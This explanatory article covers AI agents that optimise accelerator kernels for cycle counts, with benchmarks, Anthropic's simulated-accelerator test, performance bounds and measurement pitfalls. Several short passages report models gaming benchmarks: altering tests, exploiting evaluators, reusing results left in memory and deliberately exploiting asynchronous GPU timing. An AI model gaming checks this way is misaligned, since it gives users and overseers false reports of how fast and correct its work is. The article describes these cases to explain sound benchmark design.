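# AI agents that optimise hardware kernels for cycle counts: how results are validated and how benchmarks are gamed

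## Kernels, clock cycles and the agents that optimise them

A kernel is a small low-level program that does one computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an accelerator or processor. It is different from the kernel of an operating system. An accelerator is a chip built for heavy parallel arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and neural processing units (NPUs). Large language models spend most of their running time in a few kernels, chiefly those for matrix multiplication and for attention, the operation that relates each word of a text to the others. In their survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) argue that the quality of these kernels often matters more to a system's speed and cost than the chip's peak performance.

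Good kernels take experts a long time to write. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a fast attention kernel that appeared five years after the Transformer, the model design that needed it. After NVIDIA released a new generation of GPUs, adapting the algorithm took two more years. Researchers now give much of this work to AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a compiler and a timer. The agent starts from a slow, trusted program and has to return a faster one that computes the same thing. A benchmark then scores the new program by how many clock cycles or how much time it takes.

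### Clock cycles and two kinds of parallelism

A chip's clock is a signal that ticks at a steady rate, and the chip advances its work by one step at each tick, called a clock cycle. A kernel's cycle count is the number of cycles from start to finish, which either the hardware or a simulator can count. Its time in seconds depends on the clock rate as well as on the code. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public kernel benchmark SOL-ExecBench locks its GPU at 1,500 MHz for official timing, so a cycle lasts two-thirds of a nanosecond. The paper's own GPUs ran unlocked, at up to about 1,965 MHz, and the same kernels appeared about 1.19 times as fast on them.

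Two kinds of parallelism relevant here let kernels do more work per cycle. A vector instruction applies one operation to many numbers at once, which is also called SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data"). A very long instruction word (VLIW) packs several instructions, such as a load from memory, an addition and a store to memory, into a bundle that the chip issues in one cycle.

On an idealised machine where every instruction takes one cycle, a kernel that adds 5 to each of 1,024 numbers takes 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 cycles if it uses a separate load, addition and store for each number. With vector instructions that handle eight numbers at once, it processes 128 groups and takes 3 × 128 = 384 cycles. If the machine can also issue a load, an addition and a store in the same cycle, the kernel can load one group while it adds 5 to the previous group and stores the one before that. It then takes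 128 + 2 = 130 cycles, because the last group needs two more cycles after its load for its addition and store.

The kernel performs the same additions on the same numbers in all three versions, so the whole gain comes from how the work is arranged. On a VLIW machine, the compiler or the programmer has to work out which operations can share a bundle. An addition, for example, cannot share one with the load that supplies its number. An agent can try many arrangements and measure each one. Anthropic's simulated accelerator test, which *CORAL* (2026) uses as a stress test for a multi-agent search system, combines both kinds of parallelism.

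### The agent's loop

Systems differ in how many agents they run and how they divide the labour, but the basic cycle is much the same everywhere.

1. The agent reads the reference implementation, the simple and trusted version of the computation, along with the input sizes and number formats. In the system of Qu and colleagues, each search starts with no example kernel and never sees an official score.
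2. It proposes code. Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, gave each worker agent a brief that named one kernel and one change to try, while "architect" agents designed whole kernels afresh.
3. A compiler turns the code into machine instructions or rejects it with an error message, which goes back to the agent. On an unfamiliar chip this is a real hurdle. Chun's agents had to build up 141 rules about which forms the chip and its compiler would accept.
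4. The evaluator, the code that runs and scores submissions, executes the kernel on test inputs and compares its output with the reference's. The two need to match only within a tolerance, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding.
5. The evaluator measures the cycles or the time. Many systems add a profiler, a tool that shows which parts of the kernel use them up.
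6. The agent revises the code and goes round again. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, instruct their agent to continue until the code passes every check and runs at least 5% faster than the output of PyTorch's own optimising compiler, torch.compile.

Progress through the loop is uneven. On one problem, the best kernel of Qu and colleagues came from a lineage of 270 steps that raised the speedup from 6.25 to 27.36, though 76 of those steps left the speed unchanged or reduced it. Their system archives every correct kernel because a slow design can lead to the fastest one.

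Much of the improvement comes from feedback. When Ouyang and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek-R1 error messages and profiler output and had it revise its code over ten turns, the share of mid-level problems on which it beat the baseline rose from 36% to 72%. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (METR, 2025), an early agent experiment, raised the best speedup across a set of existing models from 1.05 to 1.81, mainly by running them in an agent loop and improving the prompts.

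It also matters who does the timing. In AMD's *AgentKernelArena*, the agent only optimises and the framework does all the measuring, because agents that timed their own code would each do it slightly differently. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having an external judge test each kernel on hidden inputs. The judge draws the inputs for the final grade from a different secret seed than the one used for the practice scores.

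In Chun's run, up to 36 agents at a time worked for 12 days in September 2026 on three kernels from one layer of the language model Gemma-4-12B. The kernels were for RNGD, an NPU with little public documentation. The competition's organisers supplied a baseline program for comparison, and speedup here is its cycle count divided by the new kernel's.

| Kernel | Baseline cycles | Final cycles | Speedup |
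|---|---|---|---|
| Attention input projection | 250,514 | 66,817 | 3.75 |
| Attention output projection | 404,633 | 36,227 | 11.17 |
| Feed-forward block | 3,703,473 | 193,246 | 19.16 |

The competition combined the three speedups into a geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which came to 9.293. This score put the entry seventh of 79 teams on the public leaderboard.

### The task in symbols

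Let $r$ be the reference implementation and $k$ a candidate kernel. Let $S$ be the benchmark's configurations, each one a setting of sizes and other parameters, and let $T$ be its test inputs. Write $c(k,s)$ for the number of cycles that $k$ takes at configuration $s$. The agent has to find

$$k^{*}=\arg\min_{k}\Big(\prod_{s\in S}c(k,s)\Big)^{1/|S|}\quad\text{subject to}\quad |k(x)-r(x)|\le a+b\,|r(x)|\ \text{ for every } x\in T.$$

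The quantity on the left is the geometric mean of the cycle counts. Because the baseline's counts are fixed, minimising this mean is equivalent to maximising the geometric mean speedup. The condition on the right applies to each output number separately, where $a$ is the absolute tolerance and $b$ is the relative tolerance.

Published formulations of the objective differ slightly. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) minimises the kernel's running time, subject to a verification function returning 1. *Beyond Experience* (2026), on kernels for NPUs, ranks candidates by the share of test cases they pass and uses running time only to break ties, so a search can also rank kernels that are partly wrong.

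Both halves of the formula only approximate what the user wants. The user needs $k$ to agree with $r$ on every input it will meet, and $T$ contains only some of them. Poddar and colleagues describe their numerical checks as "finite tests, not equivalence proofs". Checking a kernel by reading its code is rarely practical. Qu and colleagues report that their kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines and that a wrong kernel usually returns plausible numbers instead of crashing. One of their fastest kernels gave correct output at every size in the benchmark but overflowed its 16-bit number format on stress inputs that the team had added. After they rejected it, their result on that problem fell from 1.62 times the baseline's speed to about 0.48 times.

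The user cares about the running time of a whole program, at the user's own sizes and on the user's own machine. A low cycle count at the configurations in $S$ is sometimes only weak evidence of that. Budanaz and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of four code-speed benchmarks, in which only 6.11% of the implementations labelled as performant were significantly faster than the standard ones when re-timed over 30 runs.

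### KernelBench

Most later work builds on KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton released in February 2025. It consists of 250 problems in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as one matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a kernel can fuse into one to avoid writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. For each problem, the AI model receives a Python class named Model and must return a class named ModelNew that computes the same thing faster.

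The evaluator runs both classes on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs. It then compares their wall-clock time, measured in seconds rather than cycles, over repeated trials. The developers' introduction, Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, gives absolute and relative tolerances of 0.01, which it calls generous, and says input sizes are fixed by design. The project aimed to produce specialised kernels cheaply, so a kernel that works only at the listed sizes still counts as correct.

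The headline metric is the share of problems on which the new code is both correct and more than $p$ times as fast as the baseline:

$$\text{fast}_p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\text{correct}_i\wedge\text{speedup}_i>p\big).$$

Setting $p=0$ gives the plain correctness rate, and $p=1$ gives the share of problems on which the model beat PyTorch.

The original scores are now only of historical interest. With a single attempt per problem, DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch on 12% of Level 1 problems, 36% of Level 2 problems and 2% of Level 3 problems. OpenAI's o1 scored 10%, 24% and 12% on the same levels, and GPT-4o scored 4%, 5% and 0%.

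A year later, Dai and colleagues reported that their agent, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write GPU kernels, produced correct code for 98.8% of the problems and beat ordinary PyTorch on 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model, reached 95.2% and 90.4% in the same comparison. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) then tightened the tests and gave PyTorch a faster arithmetic mode. Under those rules, GPT-5.5's best of five attempts was still correct on 98.4% of problems but faster than PyTorch on only 53%. The GPUs, baselines and numbers of attempts differ too much for an exact comparison with 2025. Even so, passing the benchmark's own correctness tests is no longer the main difficulty, and the measured speedup depends heavily on the rules.

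SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, won a kernel contest at the MLSys conference with code written entirely by off-the-shelf coding agents. Researchers have also moved to harder problem sets. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) criticises KernelBench for drawing its problems from older networks such as ResNet and BERT, and takes its own from recent models. By November 2026, Qu and colleagues' Claude Opus 5.5 agents had produced a correct kernel for all 235 SOL-ExecBench problems. On the 209 problems for which the team published results, the kernels ran 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's optimised PyTorch baseline.

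KernelBench's design has remained useful longer than its scores. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) takes its problems from production systems but keeps the PyTorch references and still checks that code compiles, then that it is correct, then that it is fast. Budanaz and colleagues adapted most of their machine-learning problems from KernelBench. The benchmark has also needed repairs. Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains it, enlarged dozens of problems in *KernelBench v0.1* because they finished in microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel obscured any difference in quality. The test of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. *KernelBench v0.1* also lists ways that models had exploited the evaluator.

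### Three ways a score can mislead

A better score usually means faster code, but it can overstate the benefit to the user in three ways. Wrong code that passes gives correct output on the test inputs but not on others. The kernel that adds 5 to each of 1,024 numbers would do this if it overflowed on large numbers and the tests held only small ones. Evaluator interference raises the score without speeding up the computation, by changing or exploiting the tests, the timer or retained state. For instance, the kernel could return an answer that an earlier run left in memory. Specialisation produces code that is correct at the benchmark's settings but exploits facts about its inputs or sizes that do not hold for the general task, such as a list length that is always divisible by eight.

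## A worked example: Anthropic's simulated accelerator test

In early 2024, Anthropic began testing job applicants by asking them to speed up a kernel for an accelerator simulated in Python. Tristan Hume describes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how he designed the test and why he had to keep changing it. More than 1,000 candidates completed it. It stopped working as a timed test when Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4.5, matched the best of them within the two-hour limit. Anthropic moved applicants to puzzles on a more unusual machine, and in January 2026 it released the original test for anyone to try without a time limit.

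Engineers and AI agents have since worked on the same small program, and several engineers have explained their solutions step by step. The machine is also simple enough that a reader can work out by hand most of what determines the score.

### The simulated machine

The machine is a single-core VLIW design. It issues one bundle of operations per cycle, and each operation needs a slot of the right type.

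| Slot type | Slots per cycle | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar arithmetic | 12 | One operation on single numbers |
| Vector arithmetic | 6 | The same operation on eight numbers at once |
| Load | 2 | Copy one number, or eight neighbouring numbers, from main memory |
| Store | 2 | Copy one number, or eight neighbouring numbers, back to main memory |
| Flow | 1 | Select between two values, or jump to another instruction |

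A full bundle therefore performs 12 + 6 × 8 = 60 arithmetic operations. Arithmetic slots cannot access main memory. The kernel engineer trirpi explains in a guide to the machine that the program must first load its data into a 1,536-word scratch memory, which serves as registers. All reads happen at the start of a cycle and all writes at the end, so no operation can use a result from its own bundle.

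The load slots are the main bottleneck. One load can fetch eight numbers only if they are adjacent in memory. Baidya points out in *Anthropic's Kernel Optimization Challenge, Part 1* that if eight inputs need numbers from eight scattered places, the kernel needs eight separate loads, which take four cycles.

Hume modelled the machine loosely on Google's TPUs but left out much of what makes real chips hard to predict. Peter Cawley's *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* lists some of the simplifications: every instruction takes exactly one cycle, there are no cache effects, and the task needs no branching.

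### The task

The kernel receives 256 inputs and a binary tree of height 10. The tree has levels 0 to 10 and 2,047 nodes, and each node holds a random number. Each input consists of a number and a position in the tree, which is the root at the start. In each of 16 rounds, every input goes through four steps:

1. It fetches the number stored at its current node.
2. It combines that number with its own by XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.
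3. It passes the result through a hash, a fixed scrambling function with six stages. The output becomes the input's new number.
4. It moves to the left child if the new number is even and to the right child if it is odd. From the bottom level it returns to the root.

Where an input goes next depends on the hash, so a kernel has to carry out each input's 16 steps in order. The inputs do not affect each other, and all the parallelism comes from processing many of them at once, usually as 32 groups of eight.

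There are 256 × 16 = 4,096 steps. The released starting code takes 147,734 cycles, or about 36 per step, because it puts only one operation in each bundle and never uses the vector slots.

### The load and arithmetic bounds

*I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), an engineer's account of a solution, begins with two estimates of how fast the kernel could possibly run. One counts loads. Each step fetches one node, so a kernel that goes to memory every time needs 4,096 loads, and at two loads per cycle these take

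$$\frac{4{,}096}{2}=2{,}048\ \text{cycles}.$$

The other counts arithmetic. Each of the six hash stages combines the number with a constant, shifts the number's bits, and combines the two results. That makes three operations per stage and 18 for the whole hash. Three of the stages consist only of additions and a left shift, though, and shifting left by $s$ places is the same as multiplying by $2^s$. Such a stage simplifies to

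$$(x+C)+2^{s}x=(2^{s}+1)\,x+C.$$

The machine has a vector instruction that multiplies and adds in one operation, so these three stages need one operation each instead of three. The hash then takes 3 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 12 operations. Adding one for the XOR with the node and three for the new position gives 16 per step, or 65,536 for the whole task:

$$\frac{65{,}536}{60}\approx 1{,}092\ \text{cycles}.$$

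Without the multiply-add trick the count would be 22 operations per step and about 1,502 cycles.

Loads and arithmetic use different slots and can run in the same cycles, so whichever takes more cycles determines the minimum runtime. A kernel that fetches every node from memory needs at least 2,048 cycles, however well it schedules its arithmetic.

### Replacing lookups with selections

Near the top of the tree, an input can be at only a few nodes. In the first round all 256 inputs are at the root, so one load serves them all. In the second round each input is at one of two nodes. The kernel can load both nodes' numbers once, keep them in scratch memory and pick the right one for each input with a select operation. A select returns one of two values depending on whether a condition is zero. Here the condition is the lowest bit of the input's position.

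Level 2 has four candidates. Two selections on the lowest bit pick one candidate from each pair, and a third selection on the next bit picks between those two. This arrangement, called a selection tree, needs $2^L-1$ selections at level $L$ for each group of eight inputs.

| Tree level | Possible nodes | Selections per group | Selections per round (32 groups) | Loads avoided per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
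| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 256 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 32 | 256 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 96 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 224 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 480 | 256 |

A selection tree avoids the same number of loads at every level, but the number of selections it needs more than doubles from one level to the next. The 16 rounds pass through levels 0 to 10 and then levels 0 to 4 again, so each level in the table comes up twice. Using selection trees at levels 0 to 3 avoids half of all the loads, and the remaining 2,048 take 1,024 cycles. The kernel has to make 704 selections, which fit into the single flow slot during those cycles.

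The kernel in *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* followed these estimates closely at first. With every lookup going to memory, it took 2,107 cycles, slightly more than the bound of 2,048. Handling level 0 without lookups cut this to 1,860, saving 247 cycles compared with the 256 predicted in the table. Levels 1 and 2 then saved only 138 and 67 cycles, because the program that packed the bundles left the load slots idle for long stretches. Adding level 3 required at least 1,900 words of scratch memory, more than the machine has. The engineer solved this by listing all 16 rounds of one group before those of the next, which spread the selections out and gave a working kernel that took 1,548 cycles.

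The largest later gain came from using the scalar slots for vector work. A vector operation is equivalent to eight scalar ones, so the 12 scalar slots can do the work of one and a half extra vector operations per cycle. This change cut the time from 1,498 to 1,240 cycles, and reordering the last few groups brought it to 1,218.

Each group lookup takes eight scattered loads, and the task has 16 × 32 = 512 group lookups. Cawley reckons that selection trees can profitably replace more than 280 of them. Levels 0 to 3 account for only 256, so going further means replacing some at level 4 as well. With 280 replaced, the remaining 232 need 928 cycles of loading, so the total could still be below 1,000 cycles.

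Cawley says this is hard because the kernel has to use the slots evenly throughout. Each cycle offers the equivalent of seven and a half vector operations, two loads and one flow operation. Getting the totals into that ratio is fairly easy, but matching it in nearly every one of about 1,000 cycles is much harder, because the choice of which lookups to replace affects which operations are ready at any moment. The problem suits an agent that can try thousands of variants, since there are many combinations of small decisions to test and each attempt gets an exact score.

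### How a score of 999 fits under a bound of 1,092

The lowest score that the leaderboard's operators list for an AI model is 999 cycles, which is below the arithmetic bound of 1,092. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* gives that bound only "assuming we compute exactly as described", with 16 operations per step. In 999 cycles the arithmetic slots can perform at most 59,940 operations, or about 14.6 per step, so a kernel that fast must compute the same answer with fewer operations.

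*Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge*, which describes a solution of 1,158 cycles, explains two ways to do this. The first merges the third and fourth stages of the hash. Let $x$ be the number that enters the third stage, $y$ the number that leaves it and $z$ the output of the fourth. Let $c$ and $d$ be the constants of the two stages, and write $\oplus$ for XOR. All arithmetic wraps around at 32 bits. Then

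$$y=33x+c,\qquad z=(y+d)\oplus 512y.$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$z=(33x+(c+d))\oplus(16{,}896x+512c).$$

The kernel can compute $c+d$ and $512c$ once, in advance. Each bracket is then a single multiply-add, so the two stages take three operations instead of four. The two multiply-adds do not depend on each other, so they can also share a bundle.

The second saving concerns the final hash stage, which includes an XOR with a constant $C$. The next thing that happens to the number is an XOR with a tree node $n$. The order of XORs does not matter:

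$$(v\oplus C)\oplus n=v\oplus(n\oplus C).$$

For nodes that are already in scratch memory, the kernel can compute $n\oplus C$ in advance and leave $C$ out of the hash. Because $C$ is odd, leaving it out flips whether the result is even or odd, so the kernel has to swap left and right to compensate. Keeping levels 0 to 3 in scratch memory saves one operation per input in seven rounds. Eight rounds use those levels, but the first has no hash before it.

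A kernel can also skip some position updates. Every input returns to the root after the bottom level, so the kernel doesn't need to calculate its next position. The update after the last round is also unnecessary if the judge checks only the final numbers, as Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes. Skipping these updates works only because the benchmark fixes the height of the tree and the number of rounds.

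| Change | Operations removed | Operations left | Cycles at 60 per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16 operations per step) | 0 | 65,536 | 1,092 |
| Merge the third and fourth hash stages | 4,096 | 61,440 | 1,024 |
| Fold the last constant into stored nodes | 1,792 | 59,648 | 994 |
| Skip two position updates per input | 1,536 | 58,112 | 969 |

Neither the final figure of 969 cycles nor the earlier 1,092 is a hard limit. A real kernel also needs time to load its constants and to start and finish, and some selections take up arithmetic slots, so it will take more than 969 cycles unless it saves operations elsewhere. But someone may find a shorter way to compute the hash. A true lower bound must hold for every program that gives the right answer, so counting the operations in one program cannot establish it.

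### The scores

| Cycles | Who or what wrote the kernel | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 147,734 | Anthropic | Starting code of the released version |
| 18,532 | Anthropic | Starting code of the two-hour hiring test |
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's test-time compute harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | One casual session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness |
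| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours in the harness |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |
| 1,280 | GPT-5.4, then Claude Opus 4.6 | Several hours, with a person telling the agent to keep going |
| 1,218 | An engineer | Published in February 2026, no time limit |
| 1,158 | An engineer | No time limit, some help from language models |
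| 1,121 | GPT-5.4 | 200 rounds of a search system |
| 1,103 | Four Claude Opus 4.6 agents | 596 scored attempts, no internet access |
| 999 | Claude Fable 5 | One four-hour run at maximum effort |

A test-time compute harness is software that lets a model spend far more computing on a problem than one session would, such as by making many attempts and keeping the best. The six Claude scores from 2,164 to 1,363 come from Hume. According to the notes that Anthropic (2026) published with the code, all six runs began from the two-hour version's code, which takes 18,532 cycles. The score of 1,363 cycles is therefore a 13.6-fold speedup over the code Claude received. *CORAL* gives the speedup as 108-fold, which is relative to the released starting code.

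Opus 4's 2,164 cycles are just above the load bound of 2,048. Every later score is below that bound, so all of those kernels must have avoided some of the lookups. Hume watched Opus 4.5 get stuck at this point in a two-hour session, apparently the one that produced the score of 1,790. The model passed Anthropic's hiring threshold in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded that memory bandwidth made further progress impossible. Hume says most human candidates reach the same conclusion. When he told the model what cycle count was achievable, it found a way round the bottleneck. This hint, though only a number, may have contributed to the score of 1,790.

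The next few scores depend as much on how people ran the models as on which models they used. In March 2026 an engineer gave GPT-5.4 the task in a single session of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and described the result in *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*. The model reached 1,523 cycles in about two hours and later 1,347. It sometimes stopped early, despite an instruction to continue until it got below 1,000, and the engineer had to type "keep going". Claude Opus 4.6 then reduced the same kernel to 1,280 cycles but made no further progress.

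*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same two companies' coding tools as baselines. The best of three plain Codex runs with GPT-5.4 reached 1,667 cycles, with a kernel it found in the fourth of up to 100 rounds. The paper's own system adds a second agent that reads the record of past attempts and rewrites the first agent's instructions, notes and tools, but does not write kernels itself. With it, GPT-5.4 reached 1,138 cycles in 100 rounds, at an average of $1.23 per round, and 1,121 after 200.

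*CORAL* shows a similar spread with Claude Opus 4.6. A conventional evolutionary search, in which fixed rules decide which earlier kernel the model should modify next, reached 2,740 cycles after 363 attempts. One free-running agent reached 1,350 in 56 attempts. When the researchers stopped it from keeping notes, its best score worsened to 1,601. Four agents that shared their code and notes reached 1,103. About two-thirds of the new records in that run came from an agent that had built on another's kernel. *CORAL* describes 1,363 as the best result known beforehand, but the human solution of 1,218 cycles had been public since February.

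The score of 999 comes from the leaderboard run by the investment firm Paradigm, which lists 667 players and 14,165 submissions for the challenge. The judge runs each kernel on nine fresh sets of random numbers and records the worst result. Paradigm lists Fable 5's score and a few other model runs for reference, outside the competition, so 999 is not necessarily the record. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1,378 in a three-hour run. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, reached 1,990 in three hours and 1,404 in 48 hours. Paradigm warns that these are "single data points" and that a repeat might come out differently. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is large, but it is based on one run of each, and Fable 5 had an extra hour.

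Some of the improvement on Claude's early scores came from a compiler rather than from hand tuning or language models. Baidya reports that tinygrad, an open-source machine-learning library, reached 1,340 cycles with a fairly generic compiler backend. A compiler that could already pack VLIW bundles well would have beaten Opus 4.5's best result.

### The best human score

Anthropic has not disclosed the fastest human solution. Its published list of scores ends with a row of question marks and the comment that the best human performance is "substantially better" than 1,363 cycles. Hume makes the same claim for people working without a time limit. The best human result within two hours was about 1,790 cycles.

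An earlier report seems to contradict this. When Opus 4.5 came out, VentureBeat wrote that the model, working in Claude Code without a time limit, had matched the best human candidate ever. The accounts are compatible if VentureBeat meant the best candidate under the two-hour limit, which is the comparison Hume makes for the Claude Code session, but its wording is unclear.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether Fable 5's 999 cycles beat the best applicant's solution. The public solutions give only partial evidence. The 1,158-cycle kernel ranked 32nd on the leaderboard when its author described it, so 31 entries were already at least as fast. About two weeks after the test's release, Cawley wrote that a score below 1,000 was possible.

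It is also unclear how much AI tools contributed to the "human" scores. Hume's rules allowed applicants to use them, and the person with the best two-hour result had relied heavily on Claude 4. Language models helped the author of the 1,158-cycle kernel spot the algebraic shortcuts. The leaderboard ranks accounts regardless of the tools their owners used. Even the cycle counts were unreliable in the first day's submissions to Anthropic, because every solution below 1,300 cycles came from a language model that had altered the tests.

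## What a cycle count measures and what it leaves out

Fable 5's score of 999 cycles on Anthropic's test is an exact number, but nobody can convert it into seconds, because the simulated machine has no clock rate. On a real chip, a kernel's elapsed time is roughly

$$t=\frac{C}{f}+o,$$

where $C$ is the number of cycles, $f$ is the clock frequency and $o$ is the fixed cost of launching the kernel and waiting for it to finish. Some benchmarks take $C$ from a simulator, some read it from counters on the chip, and most GPU benchmarks measure $t$.

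| Measure | Why it repeats | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cycles | The simulator takes the same steps every time | Everything its designer did not model |
| Hardware cycles | Changes in clock speed mostly cancel out | The clock speed itself, and any work outside the counted window |
| Elapsed time | It repeats only if the tester controls the conditions and averages many runs | The reason for a gain, and the energy used |

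### Cycles counted by a simulator

Anthropic's simulator code, reproduced in Mintlify's *Machine Class Overview*, adds one to the counter for every bundle that contains at least one operation other than a debugging instruction, whether the bundle holds a single addition or is full. If a kernel has no jumps, its score is the number of such bundles, and it is the same on any computer and on every run. An agent can therefore trust an improvement of one cycle in 1,000, which would be hard to distinguish from measurement noise on most real hardware.

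A cycle count is only as accurate as the hardware model that produces it. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* notes that a programmer can ignore branching, slow instructions, caches and nearly all memory hazards (cases where a load and a store touch the same address, so their order matters). Hume also removed the multiple cores that his first version had, so a kernel never competes with another core for memory.

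Some of the optimisations that lower the count would work less well on a real chip. Tight bundle packing is the most vulnerable because it relies on the simulator making every result available to the next bundle. If an addition took four cycles and a load took dozens, a kernel that used each result immediately would stall or, on a VLIW chip that leaves timing to the compiler, read an old value. A scheduler could fill the gaps with work on other groups of inputs, but that would mean keeping more half-finished groups in scratch memory, which was already scarce.

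Unrolling all 16 rounds into one long program adds no cycles for fetching instructions in the simulator, but on a real chip, about 1,000 wide bundles might not fit in the instruction cache. The value of selection trees would depend on the chip. The whole tree of 2,047 numbers is about 8 kilobytes and would fit in the fastest cache of many processors, so lookups might take less time than the simulator's load limit implies. The algebraic shortcuts are the most likely to still help on a real chip because they reduce the number of operations, though they would help less on a chip that multiplies slowly.

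Chun measured this kind of gap on the RNGD chip. The chip's compiler plans a schedule before the kernel runs, and the planned cycle count works much like a simulator's score. The agents at first used this count to decide which candidates to run on the chip. The kernels from the 18 changes they accepted took 1.75 to 2.38 times as many cycles as planned. The ratio drifted as the kernels changed, so the planned counts could misrank candidates. Four candidates with planned gains of 6.7% to 14% gained at most 2.7% on the device. Each device measurement came from a single run, so the individual ratios are rough. The planned count did track large structural changes, and the agents kept it as a filter while using device runs to choose between candidates.

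### Cycles read from the hardware

A counter on the chip includes the delays that a simple simulator leaves out. Counting cycles also removes most of the effect of a changing clock, since a kernel that does only arithmetic needs the same number of cycles at any frequency. But memory usually runs on its own clock, so a 400-nanosecond wait for memory lasts 600 cycles when the chip runs at 1,500 MHz and 786 cycles at 1,965 MHz. Two hardware counts are therefore strictly comparable only if the chip ran at the same speed for both.

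The cycle count also depends on where counting starts and stops. RNGD has two clusters of processing units, and the host computer starts one slightly after the other. The competition's first grader counted cycles over a single window covering both clusters, so it included this delay. On the attention output projection, the delay had a median of 12,500 cycles, about a third of the final kernel's 36,227. When Chun re-ran the same program minutes apart, the slowest run typically took 8.5% longer than the fastest.

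The organisers replaced the grader partway through. The new one counts cycles for each cluster separately, takes the slower cluster's count, and reports the median of three runs on different inputs. With the new grader, the standard deviation on the same kernel was typically 0.64% of the mean. This figure and the earlier one are different statistics, but the drop is too large to be explained by that difference.

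Chun also tried to cancel the remaining noise by submitting the candidate and the current best kernel in pairs, one second apart. If the same disturbance had affected both runs, their errors would have been correlated. The correlation across 1,354 pairs was −0.001, so pairing reduced the noise no more than ordinary repetition would. The two jobs overlapped in only 35% of the pairs that Chun could time.

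AMD's benchmark for its laptop NPUs uses hardware cycles in another way. Kalade and Schelle (2025), in *NPUEval*, asked language models to write 102 common machine-learning kernels in C++ and ran them on a Ryzen 9 7940HS laptop chip. They preferred real hardware partly because simulators are usually much slower, which limits how often an agent can try again. Each processing tile has a vector unit and a scalar unit, and the score is

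$$\text{vectorisation score}=\frac{\text{cycles spent on vector instructions}}{\text{total cycles}},$$

with zero for any kernel that gives wrong output. The average was about 10%, even when the models received compiler errors and example kernels. Good open-source kernels reach only 10% to 30%: one that adds two lists scored 13%, and an optimised convolution scored 30%.

On the first attempt, GPT-4o mini passed 58.8% of the tests, while the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 21.6%. Small models tended to write plain loops that handle one number at a time, which are correct but slow, whereas stronger models attempted vector code and often called functions that do not exist. These results show why the benchmark needed more than a correctness test, but the models date from early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to current agents.

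A ratio of cycles is still an indirect measure of speed. If a kernel spends 100 of its 1,000 cycles on vector instructions, it scores 10%. Adding 100 cycles of useless vector work raises the score to 18% but makes the kernel slower. In the benchmark's results, DeepSeek-R1 wrote one ReLU kernel without example code, which scored 47%, and another with it, which scored 26%. Kalade and Schelle attribute the drop to hints in the examples that were meant for a different compiler. However, the first kernel handled 16 numbers at a time and the second handled 32, so it is impossible to tell from the percentages alone which was faster.

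*OptiML* (2026), a system that uses profiler counters to guide its search, reports the same hazard on GPUs, where its counters sometimes improved while the elapsed time got worse. It therefore includes measured time in its reward and treats the counters only as hints.

### Elapsed time

Time is what users pay for, and it is the hardest of the three to measure well.

The clock is one source of error because a GPU adjusts its frequency to its temperature and power draw. Chu and Li (2026), in *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch*, report that measurements taken minutes or hours apart typically vary by 5% to 15%. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), a comparison of GPU programming languages, records a larger swing, with the clock rising from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz in one session. A tester who timed all the runs of one program and then all the runs of another could mistake that rise for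 a 1.8-fold speedup.

One remedy is to alternate between the programs, so that both run under the same conditions. Another is to lock the clock. Chu and Li run a heavy matrix multiplication for about 1.5 seconds and then lock the GPU at the median frequency it sustained. They avoid the peak frequency because the chip cannot hold it under load.

Caches make repeated runs look faster than the first, because some of the inputs may still be in fast memory. Many benchmarks therefore overwrite the cache before each timed run. This makes the test repeatable but not always realistic, because in a working model the previous kernel has often just produced the next one's input, and part of it may still be in the cache. Other state can also persist between runs. One kernel in *What Irregularity Costs* fills a hash table, and a second launch on the same table would find every entry already there, so the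 benchmark gives each launch fresh data.

Asynchronous execution causes a different error. The main processor puts a kernel in the GPU's queue and moves on without waiting, so a timer that stops at that point measures only the queueing. Some agents have exploited this deliberately, which is a form of evaluator interference. The usual fix is synchronisation, which makes the processor wait until the GPU has finished. But waking the waiting program also takes time, about 130 microseconds in *What Irregularity Costs*.

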